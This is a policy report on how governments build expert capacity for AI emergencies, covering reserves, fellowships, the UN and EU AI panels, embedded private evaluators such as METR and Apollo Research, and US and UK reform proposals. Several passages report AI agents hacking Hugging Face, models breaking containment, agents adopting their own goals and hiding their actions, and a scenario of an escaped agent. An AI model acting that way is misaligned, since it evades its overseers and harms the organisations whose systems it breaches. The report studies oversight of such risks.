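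On 1 December, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) mistakenly published a draft website to recruit volunteers who would advise the Defense Department in emergencies. It soon took the site down. Dagens' *Trump team accidentally leaks website for DOGE style AI emergency* (2026) summarises The Washington Sun's report on the site. Volunteers would keep their day jobs and probably serve as special government employees. They would have to be American citizens with security clearances, and they would not advise on matters tied to their own employers. OPM was still working out the conflict-of-interest rules with ethics officials.

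If applicants must already have a security clearance, the Office of Personnel Management could build the reserve quickly, but the reserve would mostly attract former officials and defence contractor staff and miss many of the researchers who know the newest AI models. The focus on the Defense Department is also narrow, since an accident with an AI agent might first affect hospitals or banks.

The Washington Sun also quoted Loren DeJonge Schulman of the Federation of American Scientists, who thought a "band aid" of outside advisers would not be enough. The administration had pushed thousands of technology workers out of federal jobs, and more than a thousand people had left the main cybersecurity agency. Part-time volunteers can't easily replace them, because someone inside an agency has to notice that a system is failing before anyone can call the reserve.

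### Does a reserve save money?

Suppose a government thinks it might need 500 AI specialists in a crisis. Using invented figures, employing them all at $300,000 each, including overheads, would cost $150 million a year. If it instead employed 100 and paid 400 reservists $1,500 a day for ten days' training a year, the permanent staff would cost $30 million and the reservists $6 million, for a total of $36 million. The saving comes from paying 400 of the specialists for ten days a year instead of employing them full time.

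| | 500 permanent staff | 100 permanent staff and 400 reservists |
|---|---|---|
| Pay in a year without a crisis | $150 million | $36 million |
| Days of work, if permanent staff work 220 days a year | 110,000 | 26,000 |
| Cost of each day's work | About $1,360 | About $1,380 |
| Pay if every reservist serves 130 days | $150 million | $108 million |

The reserve costs no less per day of work than permanent staff, so the government saves money only by buying less than a quarter as much work. This is sensible only if the other 400 people would have had little to do between crises. At AISI, permanent staff spent the time between crises building the tests they later used on Claude Mythos Preview.

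Calling up the reservists costs extra, but in this example they would have to serve 200 days a year before the reserve became the more expensive option, and special government employees can normally serve only 130. Administrative costs would not change the result much either. Top Secret clearances for 400 people would cost at least $2 million, and an office of 30 people at $200,000 each would add $6 million a year. The daily rate of $1,500 is a bigger problem, because the federal limit for outside experts works out to roughly $625 a day and Congress would probably have to approve the higher rate.

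The sum's most important assumption is that all the reservists would come. In a large cyber attack, AI companies, banks and cloud computing firms would want them at the same time as the government. If half the reservists stayed with their employers, the government would have 300 specialists instead of 500. It could recruit 800 reservists in the hope of getting 400, which would add only $6 million a year for training days. But it would need to find 800 people with the right skills and clearances, and far more than half of them might still stay with their employers in a crisis.

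A reserve therefore makes most sense for unusual skills that an agency seldom needs. It is a poor source of first responders, who have to be available when everyone else is busy.

### Fellowships and turnover

Fellowships and fixed-term jobs are a middle option between a reserve and a permanent career. The US Tech Force, a two-year federal programme for engineers, had taken on about 500 people by mid-November 2026 (Robles, 2026, *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks*). That is less than half the number who had left the cybersecurity agency, though not all of those who left were engineers. Horizon, a non-profit that places specialists in government, has launched an AI Rapid Response Fellowship to move experienced technical and policy staff into federal offices more quickly (Horizon, *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*).

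OPM is also looking for younger staff. In August it set a goal that at least 33% of people hired from outside government be early in their careers (Newhouse, 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*). Recent graduates cost less and are less likely to own valuable shares in an AI company, but agencies also need people with enough experience to tell a company's chief scientist that a test is inadequate.

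Regular turnover is useful in AI because new recruits can bring first-hand knowledge of how leading companies currently train their models. Somebody who left one of those companies in 2023 doesn't have that knowledge in 2026. DARPA has relied on short terms for decades, although its managers mostly fund research and don't have to respond to emergencies.

Turnover also leaves posts empty. If a team has 100 posts, people stay for two years on average, and each replacement takes three to six months to arrive, between 11 and 20 posts will be empty at any time. If people stay for four years, only 6 to 11 will be empty. Newcomers also need time to learn the job, and if that takes six months, it takes up a quarter of a two-year posting.

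A team can keep part of what its members know in software, test results and written procedures. AISI's simulated networks, for example, will remain after the people who built them leave. It is harder to write down which company answers questions frankly, or why an odd result last year turned out to be a fault in the test. Japan's nuclear regulator lost much of this kind of knowledge because its staff frequently moved between posts.

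People who plan to return to an AI company may also be tempted to go easy on it. American law permanently bars former officials from representing anyone before the government on a specific matter they worked on. Stricter rules would reduce the temptation further, but they would also put people off. Lawyers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for example, interpret the existing law to mean that staff who work substantially on a matter for the government can't work on it when they return. For a researcher with one narrow specialism, giving up that work could be a bigger sacrifice than accepting a lower salary.

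### Do technical staff stay?

There is surprisingly little evidence on how well governments keep the technical experts they recruit. AISI's technical staff roughly tripled in about two years, which shows that it can recruit, but it could have grown that much whether a few people left or dozens did. The Tech Force is too new to show how many of its engineers will want to stay after their two years. To judge either body, we would need to know what share of recruits are still there after two or three years, and whether the best ones leave first.

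Pay probably limits how long experts stay more than whether they join, since the income they give up by working for the government grows every year. A technical career path with promotion would help those who want to stay. After British departments ended such career paths, an expert who wanted promotion might have had to become a manager.

Job security matters too, and is one of the few advantages a government has over a technology company. The American government has recently given up much of this advantage. *After year of pushing employees out, OPM embraces familiar recruiting playbook* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that by June 2026, after a year in which the government had pushed employees out, OPM was using recruitment methods that the Biden administration had also used. Researchers considering leaving an AI company will also have noticed that Collin Burns lasted four days at CAISSI. A higher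 salary might persuade some of them to take the risk, but it would cost less to stop dismissing new recruits.

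## What do outside panels and private evaluators add on AI?

Outside experts keep their own jobs, so a government can consult people it could never afford to hire, on subjects for which it would never hire staff. For example, a unit that tests chatbots for hacking skills has little reason to employ a specialist in farming or children's rights. Outsiders are also harder to silence. White House officials could tell CAISI to pause its public reports, but the members of an international panel don't all work for one government.

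Countries with no testers of their own must also decide whether to trust the American and British ones, and they may find a panel from many countries easier to trust. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that when the United Nations appointed its AI panel, Britain called trust in the panel's independence one of the "essential ingredients" of its legitimacy. Doubts about its members damage a panel more than they would a laboratory, because a panel mostly offers judgement, while a laboratory can let critics repeat its measurements.

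### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. According to the panel's *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries answered an open call for members. The secretary-general recommended 40 of them, with no more than two from any country, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. The British government has promised only to explore such open calls for its own emergency experts.

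The members first met on 3 March and elected two co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. They must write an annual report and can add briefs on particular concerns, but may not cover military uses of AI or prescribe policy. UN officials run the secretariat but do not review or approve the findings.

On 1 July the UN Scientific Panel on AI released its *Preliminary Report* (2026), warning that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The report also covers health, education, agriculture, the economy and child safety, a much wider range of topics than AISI covers. A full report will follow in 2027.

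Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, complained that the report smoothed over disagreements and noted only that "no member endorses every point". SAGE's minutes had the same weakness. They also pointed out that the panel warned against letting companies assess their own models, then relied heavily on evidence from those companies. The panel can't easily avoid this, because its job is to summarise existing research and it has no laboratory. It needs a body like AISI to produce evidence that doesn't come from the companies.

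The UN Scientific Panel on AI's first brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), covered the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July. The immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity, but the panel was more concerned that current training methods could lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they were doing.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, thought this was too lenient on OpenAI. In their view, a company had built and tested a system carelessly, and the law already has a remedy, which is to hold the company liable. The panel did discuss liability, but said it was hard to determine what caused such an accident and what counted as reasonable care. Both explanations could be true, since a careless company can also have a badly trained model.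 But they suggest different remedies to ministers, so a panel that is not allowed to prescribe policy still influences it by choosing which explanation to stress.

The day after the brief appeared, several panel members warned against "apocalyptic" rhetoric about AI, according to *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026), an AFP story in New Vision. One of them, Joelle Barral, is an executive at Google DeepMind, which gives her a stake in the matter but doesn't make her wrong. Readers could learn more about the range of opinion on the panel from these remarks than from the preliminary report's single sentence on the subject.

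### The EU panel

The European Union's scientific panel has a closer link to a regulator. It advises the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose AI models in the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The Act lets the panel send the office a formal "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a specific risk across the EU. The office can then demand information from the company or evaluate the model, but does not have to.

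The Commission appointed the scientific panel's members in June 2026. By late November they had helped write the AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The office asked about every case in which a model had broken containment, including whether it had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. In the Gulf of Mexico, BP supplied data only when officials knew what to request. Experts may therefore achieve more by helping a regulator ask better questions than by writing another report.

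When the panel first met in person on 23 November, it was still working out what to study first. Its members have other jobs, so they will probably learn of most dangers from published research or from the AI Office. Their power to raise an alarm is much less useful if they seldom see a danger before the regulator does.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. Its first full edition appeared in January 2025 and its second in February 2026, with shorter updates in between. About 100 experts contributed to each edition, and a panel with members from around 30 countries advised them.

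According to Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, Bengio chaired the report and had authority over its scope and its choice of writers and senior advisers. In April 2025 the British government gave notice of a £720,000 contract, without competition, for Mila, the Canadian institute Bengio founded. The contract made practical sense because Mila could employ researchers and writers who answered to Bengio.

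Bengio's last documented term as chair ended on 31 March 2026, and Kahl found no sign of a renewal. The UN panel now does similar work with a wider mandate, so governments may wonder whether they need both.

### The report for President Trump

In November 2026, ABC News reported a White House statement that Trump had commissioned a report on AI risks from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The story gave no deadline for the report and did not indicate that the council had finished it.

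The president chooses the council's members, so they are less independent of him than the UN panel is of any government. He may also pay more attention to them because he chose them.

| | Who chooses the experts | Support | Output | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel | General Assembly, from the secretary-general's list | UN secretariat | Preliminary report and first brief in 2026 | Can publish and report to the General Assembly |
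| EU panel | European Commission | AI Office | Questions for OpenAI and Anthropic | Can send formal alerts to the AI Office |
| International AI Safety Report | Mainly the chair | Paid writers and a British secretariat | Full editions in 2025 and 2026 | None |
| President's council | The president | Federal officials | Report on AI risks commissioned | Can advise the president |

### Can the panels keep up?

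The UN's AI panel works quickly by the standards of international science. The UN's climate panel takes six or seven years to complete a cycle of reports and its biodiversity panel takes three, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Tony Oweke, who wrote it, had represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI.

An annual report is still slow for AI. If its writers stop collecting evidence three months before publication, that evidence is three months old when the report comes out and 15 months old when the next edition appears, or nine months old on average. AISI found that open-weight models recently matched the best closed models' hacking skills within four to seven months. A minister who opens the report midway between editions may therefore be reading about a restricted model when anyone can already download one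 that is as good at hacking.

The preliminary report went out of date on this subject within five months, when two OpenAI models beat AISI's hardest simulated network.

The panel's briefs come out faster than its annual reports. It published its brief on the Hugging Face incident about two months afterward, as an "advance unedited version". The Council on Foreign Relations notes that briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. The extra scrutiny is probably worth the wait for questions that change slowly, such as who should pay when an AI agent causes damage. But a government that wants to know what a model released last week can do needs its own testers.

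### Does the UN panel have conflicts of interest?

Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, alleged on 25 September that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, companies the panel had assessed. The acknowledgement reported in the headline need not mean that anyone did wrong, because the UN requires members to disclose conflicts and must expect to find some. Kahl writes that the UN assessed candidates' declarations before nominating them and agreed on precautions where necessary, including keeping a member out of particular discussions.

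Other evidence supports part of the allegation. In July, Tucker and colleagues listed the panel's donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology industry. The panel had not published the amounts, any conditions or its members' individual declarations. The Council on Foreign Relations counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. These facts show ties to the industry, but not that a donor or employer changed a finding. Tucker and colleagues, among the panel's sharpest critics, said the missing information was not evidence of capture.

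A bias would be hard to detect from the panel's conclusions alone, because a reassuring report could help an AI company avoid regulation and a frightening one could advertise how powerful its models are. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson suspect that talk of uncontrollable agents already serves as this kind of advertising. So the only good test is to compare each member's interests with the work that member did, which outsiders can't do without the declarations.

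The AI panel would have precedents for publishing its members' declarations of interest. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, and the World Health Organization discloses experts' interests before meetings and reports. The UN's climate panel keeps individual declarations confidential but has a standing committee to review them. Governments could not agree on how the AI panel would make its rules, so the resolution that created the panel left this out.

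Members can have ties to governments too. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that Ukraine abstained in the vote on the appointments because it objected to Russia's nominee, who it said helped manage a leading state-owned bank. The panel's rules will have to deal with both kinds of tie.

### One scientist on several panels

Bengio also belongs to the EU's panel, so he has had a seat on all three international bodies, and he chairs the group that advises Canada's AI institute. He is one of the world's leading computer scientists, so each body had good reason to want him. But a minister should not treat agreement among the three bodies as three separate opinions.

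Since July 2025 Bengio has also sat on the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a research fund run by AISI. The fund awarded up to £697,756 to a project he leads at LawZero, a non-profit he founded. A minister told the House of Lords that the board plays no part in choosing grants, but did not answer a question about what interests its members had declared. Kahl argues that each institution checks its own decision and none has shown that it considered how the roles affect one another. He does not accuse Bengio of wrongdoing.

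### METR at Anthropic

Private evaluators can examine directly some things that panels can only read about. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

The Ukrainian journalist Dmytro Sizov (2026) reported that Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessors. Under the publication rules he quotes, Anthropic can't veto a report, but it can require METR to remove information in categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and details of how it designs its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

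The first results came in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new AI. METR's staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on computing, staffing and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They found that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as over the previous 19 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

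METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Including other developers' models in the analysis lowered the estimated rate to 1.4 times. If the central estimate is right, an annual report on Anthropic's models now has to cover what used to be about two years of improvement.

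Outsiders can't measure this acceleration by testing a finished model. METR could study it because it had inside access. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that confidential information in it could help other developers move faster. METR disclosed the redactions and listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to METR, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, not only the categories it announced in October. Readers therefore can't check much of the reasoning behind the conclusion.

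METR publicly disagreed with its host, Anthropic, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It accepted that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's threshold for an early warning.

### OpenAI's narrower terms

On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can redact confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo may publicly explain the limits it worked under.

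Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives fuller terms, which differ from METR's at Anthropic in several ways.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 11 weeks for the first assessment | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | A handful of models and selected tests and records; OpenAI decides on further requests |
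| Payment from the company | None, apart from free use of its models | None, though OpenAI pays for computing and equipment |
| What the company can remove | Any non-public information, in the first assessment | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Unreleased models | METR published an estimate based partly on internal data | Transluce may publish nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |

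Transluce can take a dispute to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive its full findings. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September, and several safety researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the programme fell far short of that. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that it missed the pledge but praised the choice of evaluators and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them.

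The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most serious limit. AI companies use their newest models themselves before selling them, so Transluce could find a danger in a model that OpenAI's staff were already using and be unable to tell the public.

### Could private evaluators replace government testers?

Anthropic compares METR to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but those examiners work for the government and can call on its legal powers, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with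 comparable ties would have to decline the audit.

The complaint about staff is hard to answer, because the equivalent of two and a half people had 11 weeks to cover a company that may be doubling its rate of progress. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, though they have to cover several companies.

The complaint about authority also applies to AISI, which tests models only with a company's consent. Private access was steadier for a while. METR's team was working at Anthropic throughout the weeks in September and October when the White House had asked American companies to keep new models from AISI. A government that had lost access could still read what METR published.

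A government could not read the parts redacted from Transluce's findings. Under Transluce's terms, the unredacted findings go to a committee of OpenAI's own foundation, and the terms do not mention any government. Private evaluators also normally lack access to secret information about weapons, and they can't order a hospital or a power company to prepare for an attack. Transluce says that embedded assessments "cannot supplant other forms of public transparency, accountability, and oversight".

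Private evaluators can therefore give government testers evidence but can't replace them. Somebody in government still has to notice what a redacted report leaves out and ask the company for it. Governments may also want to borrow evaluators, on secondment or through a reserve. METR now has commitments at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and in an emergency involving either company's models, its staff could be needed in both places at once.

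## Which reforms have been proposed, and do they fit the evidence?

Since 2021, reformers in Britain and the United States have proposed several ways to give governments more in-house expertise. Most of the British proposals concern preparing for every kind of emergency, while the main American ones would enlarge CAISSI, which was called CAISI at the time. Permanent capacity suits some hazards much better than others, so it helps to ask five questions about a risk before judging a proposal to deal with it.

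### Five questions about a risk

A government has time to assemble experts for a threat that is years away, but not for one that arrives tomorrow. According to the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), Britain would probably have only 12 hours between seeing a severe solar storm and feeling its effects. It would learn how severe the effects would be only 15 to 30 minutes beforehand. That is too little time to convene a useful committee, so the Met Office, Britain's weather service, runs a space weather centre around the clock.

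Officials can rely on written guidance and occasional meetings if knowledge of a subject changes slowly, but if it changes every few months, they need people who work on the subject daily.

University scientists will usually share what they know with the government, but a company may have commercial reasons not to. If a company won't share, the government needs a contract, a legal power or its own testers.

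How secret is it? Vetting can take a year, so a government has to clear people for secret work before it needs them.

The value of standing capacity depends partly on how often the government would use it, which can be more often than disasters happen. Pandemics are rare, but a laboratory that can test for a new virus has work every winter. If a skill is useful only in a disaster, permanent staff will be idle most of the time and may lose the skill.

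The answers differ greatly for a new virus, an asteroid, and an AI agent that escapes onto networks outside the company that built it.

| | New virus | Asteroid | Escaped AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Weeks | Often years for a large one | Hours, or none |
| Speed of change | Slow for methods, very fast for facts about the virus | Almost none in the physics; new measurements arrive daily | Months |
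| Who holds the knowledge | Hospitals, health agencies, universities and drug companies | Observatories and space agencies | Mainly the company that built it |
| Secrecy | Low, unless somebody released it deliberately | Low | High, because of trade secrets and unrepaired security flaws |
| Use between disasters | Every winter | Every night | Constant |
| Suitable mix | In-house laboratories and disease monitoring, with a broad ad hoc group | A network of existing institutions, with panels for rare decisions | In-house testers with access to company records, and a reserve for long incidents |

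When a new virus appears, standing capacity matters most at the start. Britain had scientists meeting in January 2020 but could not test enough people to show them how far the disease had spread. Later it needed advice on subjects such as ventilation and schools. More than 350 scientists contributed to SAGE, and no health agency could sensibly employ specialists in all their fields.

Astronomers found the asteroid 2024 YR4 almost eight years before its possible impact. A government could have commissioned a two-year academy study of how to deflect it and still had time to act on the results. But the long warning depended on permanent telescopes. Nobody detected the much smaller asteroid that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013 before it arrived, because it came from the direction of the Sun.

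If an AI agent escapes, officials need to know within hours what it can do, how to recognise it and whether copies are still running. The company has most of the records but also a reason to play down the problem. Government staff who had already tested the model could judge the company's answers, while a committee meeting the following week could only help to explain what had happened.

### The Lords committee's preparedness office

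The House of Lords committee wanted less secrecy, stronger challenge and longer-term thinking. The government told it that nine expert groups scrutinised some of the risks in the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), but outsiders could not easily find out who was in them. Ian Lisk chaired the Natural Hazards Partnership, a consortium of public bodies that checked parts of the assessment. He said that some of the partnership's agencies lacked the clearance to review the whole assessment. After reading the less secret of the assessment's two versions, the committee concluded that much of the information should be public. Secrecy is easier to defend for attacks than for natural hazards, because terrorists can exploit published weaknesses.

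Witnesses also told the committee that the government lacked people skilled in risk analysis, emergency planning, procurement and digital work. Sir Oliver Letwin, a former cabinet minister, thought instead that the government mostly had the skills but lacked the organisation to find the right people in a crisis. The Deepwater Horizon spill supports both views, since the American government's permanent regulator had too few engineers and the government was slow to use the scientists it found.

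The committee's main proposal was an Office for Preparedness and Resilience, at arm's length from ministers and led by a Government Chief Risk Officer. It would audit the government's preparations, set standards and keep a library of lessons from exercises and emergencies. A permanent council of outside experts would advise it, and it could form temporary groups to study particular subjects.

Letwin told the committee that a new minister or ministry would not solve the problem, because the Treasury would starve it of money and it would have no power to object. An independent office might be no better funded, but it could tell Parliament and the public which departments were unprepared. American experience suggests such an office would need supporters in more than one party, as the Government Accountability Office has.

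### *Future Proof*

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank, called for a Chief Risk Officer about six months before the Lords committee did. Its report *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021) included the post in a package of improvements to risk assessment costing £8.3 million a year. The report proposed £800,000 a year for a "red team", a group that looks for weaknesses in plans by thinking like an opponent or imagining what could go wrong. It also recommended making one body responsible for preparing for every kind of biological threat, at £1 million a year.

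For AI, they suggested spending £1.5 million a year on a scheme modelled on TechCongress, an American fellowship that places technical specialists in Congress. Another £35 million a year would provide free computing for AI safety research and other socially useful work. All the annual costs they gave total £53.4 million.

They correctly saw that the government needed more people who understood AI, but the scheme was far too small for the work that followed. By 2026 the government was spending £66 million a year on AISI, 44 times the cost of the fellowships. A few fellows could have explained AI to ministers but could not have built simulated networks and tested every leading model.

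### What did the British government change?

In its *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), the UK Government accepted the recommendation on skills but admitted that private-sector pay made data specialists hard to recruit. It agreed with the aims of the proposed office but postponed a decision on it until the Covid-19 inquiry and a review of crisis management had reported. It worried that a new body might weaken the accountability of the departments that manage each risk.

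The inquiry's first report, in 2024, also recommended an independent statutory body to assess the country's preparedness. In its Resilience Action Plan, the UK Government (2025) declined to create one, arguing that it could not outsource responsibility for its own plans. This does not really answer the recommendation, because departments could remain responsible for plans that another body inspected, just as a company remains responsible for its accounts when an auditor checks them.

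The government chose temporary panels instead. The UK Resilience Academy, its training body for emergency planners, would convene several a year to examine plans for the most serious risks. Each panel, led by an outside chair, would read documents, interview officials and send recommendations to the Cabinet Office and the department in charge. The plan included no commitment to publish the recommendations. By July 2026 the government had run one pilot, in December 2025, but had not launched the full programme (UK Government, 2026).

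Other changes went further. Eight standing panels, each with an independent chair, now challenge the NSRA, and the government says it publishes the assessment's contents except in a few highly sensitive areas. Officials also update the assessment several times a year, so advisers who raise objections, as the chief scientific advisers did in 2019, no longer have to wait three years for the next edition.

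The Government Office for Science helped set up a red team, which examined all 23 of the government's emergency response capabilities in 2026. The office has also promised an annual SAGE exercise. Modellers and behavioural scientists had not got to know one another before Covid-19, and the exercises could let them do so before the next emergency if outside scientists take part.

The government has been less successful at keeping its own arrangements stable. In September 2022 the Cabinet Office separated long-term preparation from crisis response, and a year later the UK Government (2023) reported that the split had given both more stability and capacity. In 2025 the government merged them again. A single team can pass lessons from one crisis to the next more easily, but it may also put off long-term work whenever there is an emergency. Ministers set up a UK Resilience Forum in 2021, then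 promised a new forum in the 2025 plan. The government scheduled the "inaugural meeting" of the new forum, which has the same name, for autumn 2026.

The closest thing to the proposed Chief Risk Officer is probably the Head of Resilience, a post the UK Government created in an earlier overhaul of the Cabinet Office. The holder coordinates resilience work inside and outside government, whereas the Lords wanted somebody independent to check that work.

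### How much bigger should CAISSI be?

The American proposals try to cure CAISSI's small budget, weak legal position and lack of influence.

| Proposal | Money for CAISSI | Role and powers | Location | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress | $84 million a year, or $26 million for a limited version | All its present tasks; no new legal powers | NIST | Think-tank proposal |
| America First Policy Institute | $50 million to $100 million a year | Four roles set by law | Commerce Department | Think-tank proposal, March 2026 |
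| Great American AI Act | $100 million | Licenses outside auditors of AI companies | Commerce Department, outside NIST | Draft; not introduced by summer 2026 |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million | Puts its present role into law | NIST, with a study of moving it | House science committee considered it in June 2026 |

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that works on innovation policy, calculated that the tasks the Trump administration had already given CAISI would cost $84 million. It put the centre's current funding at about $15 million a year, including part of a temporary loan. The largest item in the proposed budget is $24.6 million for developing tests and standards. Running tests and monitoring AI development would cost $13.7 million, working with industry and other countries $10.2 million, and bringing in leading researchers $3.5 million. Computing, contracts,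 management and other costs make up the rest.

IFP assumes that each employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, the $52 million for the four main tasks would pay for about 150 people. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026) put the centre's full-time staff at 20 to 30. The president's 2027 budget request of $27 million would pay for little more than IFP's limited version, which could run basic tests but could not do much of the work with industry on responding to AI incidents.

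Even $84 million may be too low, because a testing centre needs to keep many of its engineers building new tests. IFP assumes that tests can last for many years without major updates, so that their builders can move to other work. AISI's experience suggests that tests become outdated sooner, because two OpenAI models beat its hardest simulated network much earlier than it had expected.

Mahmood wrote for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports President Trump's agenda. He wants CAISI to give other agencies technical help, write standards, and report every quarter on international competition in AI. He also wants it to be a "front door" through which companies could ask the government for help, including with deregulation. He would let agencies hire up to 20 AI experts each outside the normal rules on recruitment and pay, which would ease one of the main difficulties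 in building an in-house team.

Transformer describes the Great American AI Act, drafted by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would require leading AI companies to hire an auditor licensed by CAISSI, but not to follow the auditor's recommendations. The draft would also override some state AI laws, and it has little chance of passing because too few Democrats would accept this. Obernolte and Trahan then tried to pass parts of it separately.

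Some lawmakers wanted the narrower AI Security and Innovation Act to authorise more money for CAISSI, but a House budget rule limited them to $20 million. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought that amount would let the centre do its current work "maybe a little bit better". Any bill that has not become law by 3 January 2027, when this Congress ends, will lapse. Even if a bill passes, it only permits the spending, and Congress still has to provide the money in a separate budget law.

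The White House largely left CAISSI out of its decisions in June 2026. Neither more money nor putting the centre's present duties into law would by itself make the White House consult it. The licensing power in the Great American AI Act would make CAISSI harder for companies to ignore, but would also give politicians a stronger reason to control who runs the centre.

Moving the centre to another department might help more. According to Transformer, some lawmakers have considered Energy, War and State, partly because the Commerce Department's job of promoting economic growth may conflict with finding fault in American products. The Energy Department is the strongest candidate, since it already has scientists who work with nuclear secrets and respond to emergencies. But a move could disrupt the centre for months, adding to the upheaval it has already had.

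### Which proposals suit which risks?

The five questions show that the proposals do different jobs.

| Proposal | Warning | Speed of change | Who holds the knowledge | Secrecy | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lords committee's office | Works before a crisis | Audits could fall behind AI | Relies on departments and invited experts | Would need clearance for plans against attacks | Regular audits |
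| British panels and red team | Work before a crisis | Several reviews a year | Rely on officials for plans and data | Members need clearance for the most secret plans | Regular, but part-time for outsiders |
| *Future Proof*'s AI fellows | Already in place when trouble starts | Good, if new fellows keep arriving | Bring it in from outside | Need clearance for some work | Constant, on a small scale |
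| Larger CAISSI | Can respond quickly if staff are on call | Good, if it renews its tests | Depends on companies' cooperation | Needs cleared staff and confidentiality agreements | Constant |
| Licensed auditors | May know a system before it fails | Depends on how often they look | Work with the companies | Need rules on what they may tell officials | Regular |

The office proposed by the Lords committee would be better suited to preparing for a new virus than for an escaped AI agent. Before 2020, it could have asked how many people Britain could test each day, and the answer would still have been useful a year later. But an annual audit of a company's AI models would miss most of what had changed since the previous audit.

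A larger CAISSI would help in responding to an escaped agent, but only if companies quickly gave it the necessary records. Neither a bigger budget nor a licensed auditor would guarantee that. A law requiring companies to preserve an agent's logs and hand them to officials within hours of an escape would address the problem more directly, but companies might then share less information voluntarily.

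None of these proposals would do much about asteroids, and they don't need to, because a warning network already exists. Extra money would be better spent on telescopes than on another committee.

### Would the new bodies be worth the money?

A standing body is worth paying for if its annual cost is less than the chance of a disaster each year, multiplied by the loss the disaster would cause and the share of that loss the body would prevent. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost Britain more than £300 billion in 2020. If a disaster of that size has a 1% chance of occurring each year, the average loss is £3 billion a year. Their £53.4 million package would then pay for itself by preventing 1.8% of the loss. If the chance were only 0.1%, it would have to prevent 18%.

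Nobody has measured *r* for an advisory office, so this only shows how little such a body would need to achieve. Almost any cheap proposal passes the test if the imagined disaster is large enough, so the test is a poor way to choose between proposals. The House of Lords committee cited research suggesting that the benefits of reducing disaster risks average about four times the costs, but that average covers disaster measures in general and doesn't show whether another committee would be worth having.

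The committee also blamed the Treasury's practice of discounting, which gives less weight to benefits further in the future. At a rate of 3.5% a year, £100 saved 30 years from now counts as about £36 today. This is an obstacle to a sea wall, which a government pays for now and may not need for decades. Discounting matters much less for a standing team, because the team's costs and the chance that it will be needed both recur every year and are discounted equally. The political explanation is more convincing. Ministers have to fund preparations now, but the disaster will probably happen when somebody else is in office.

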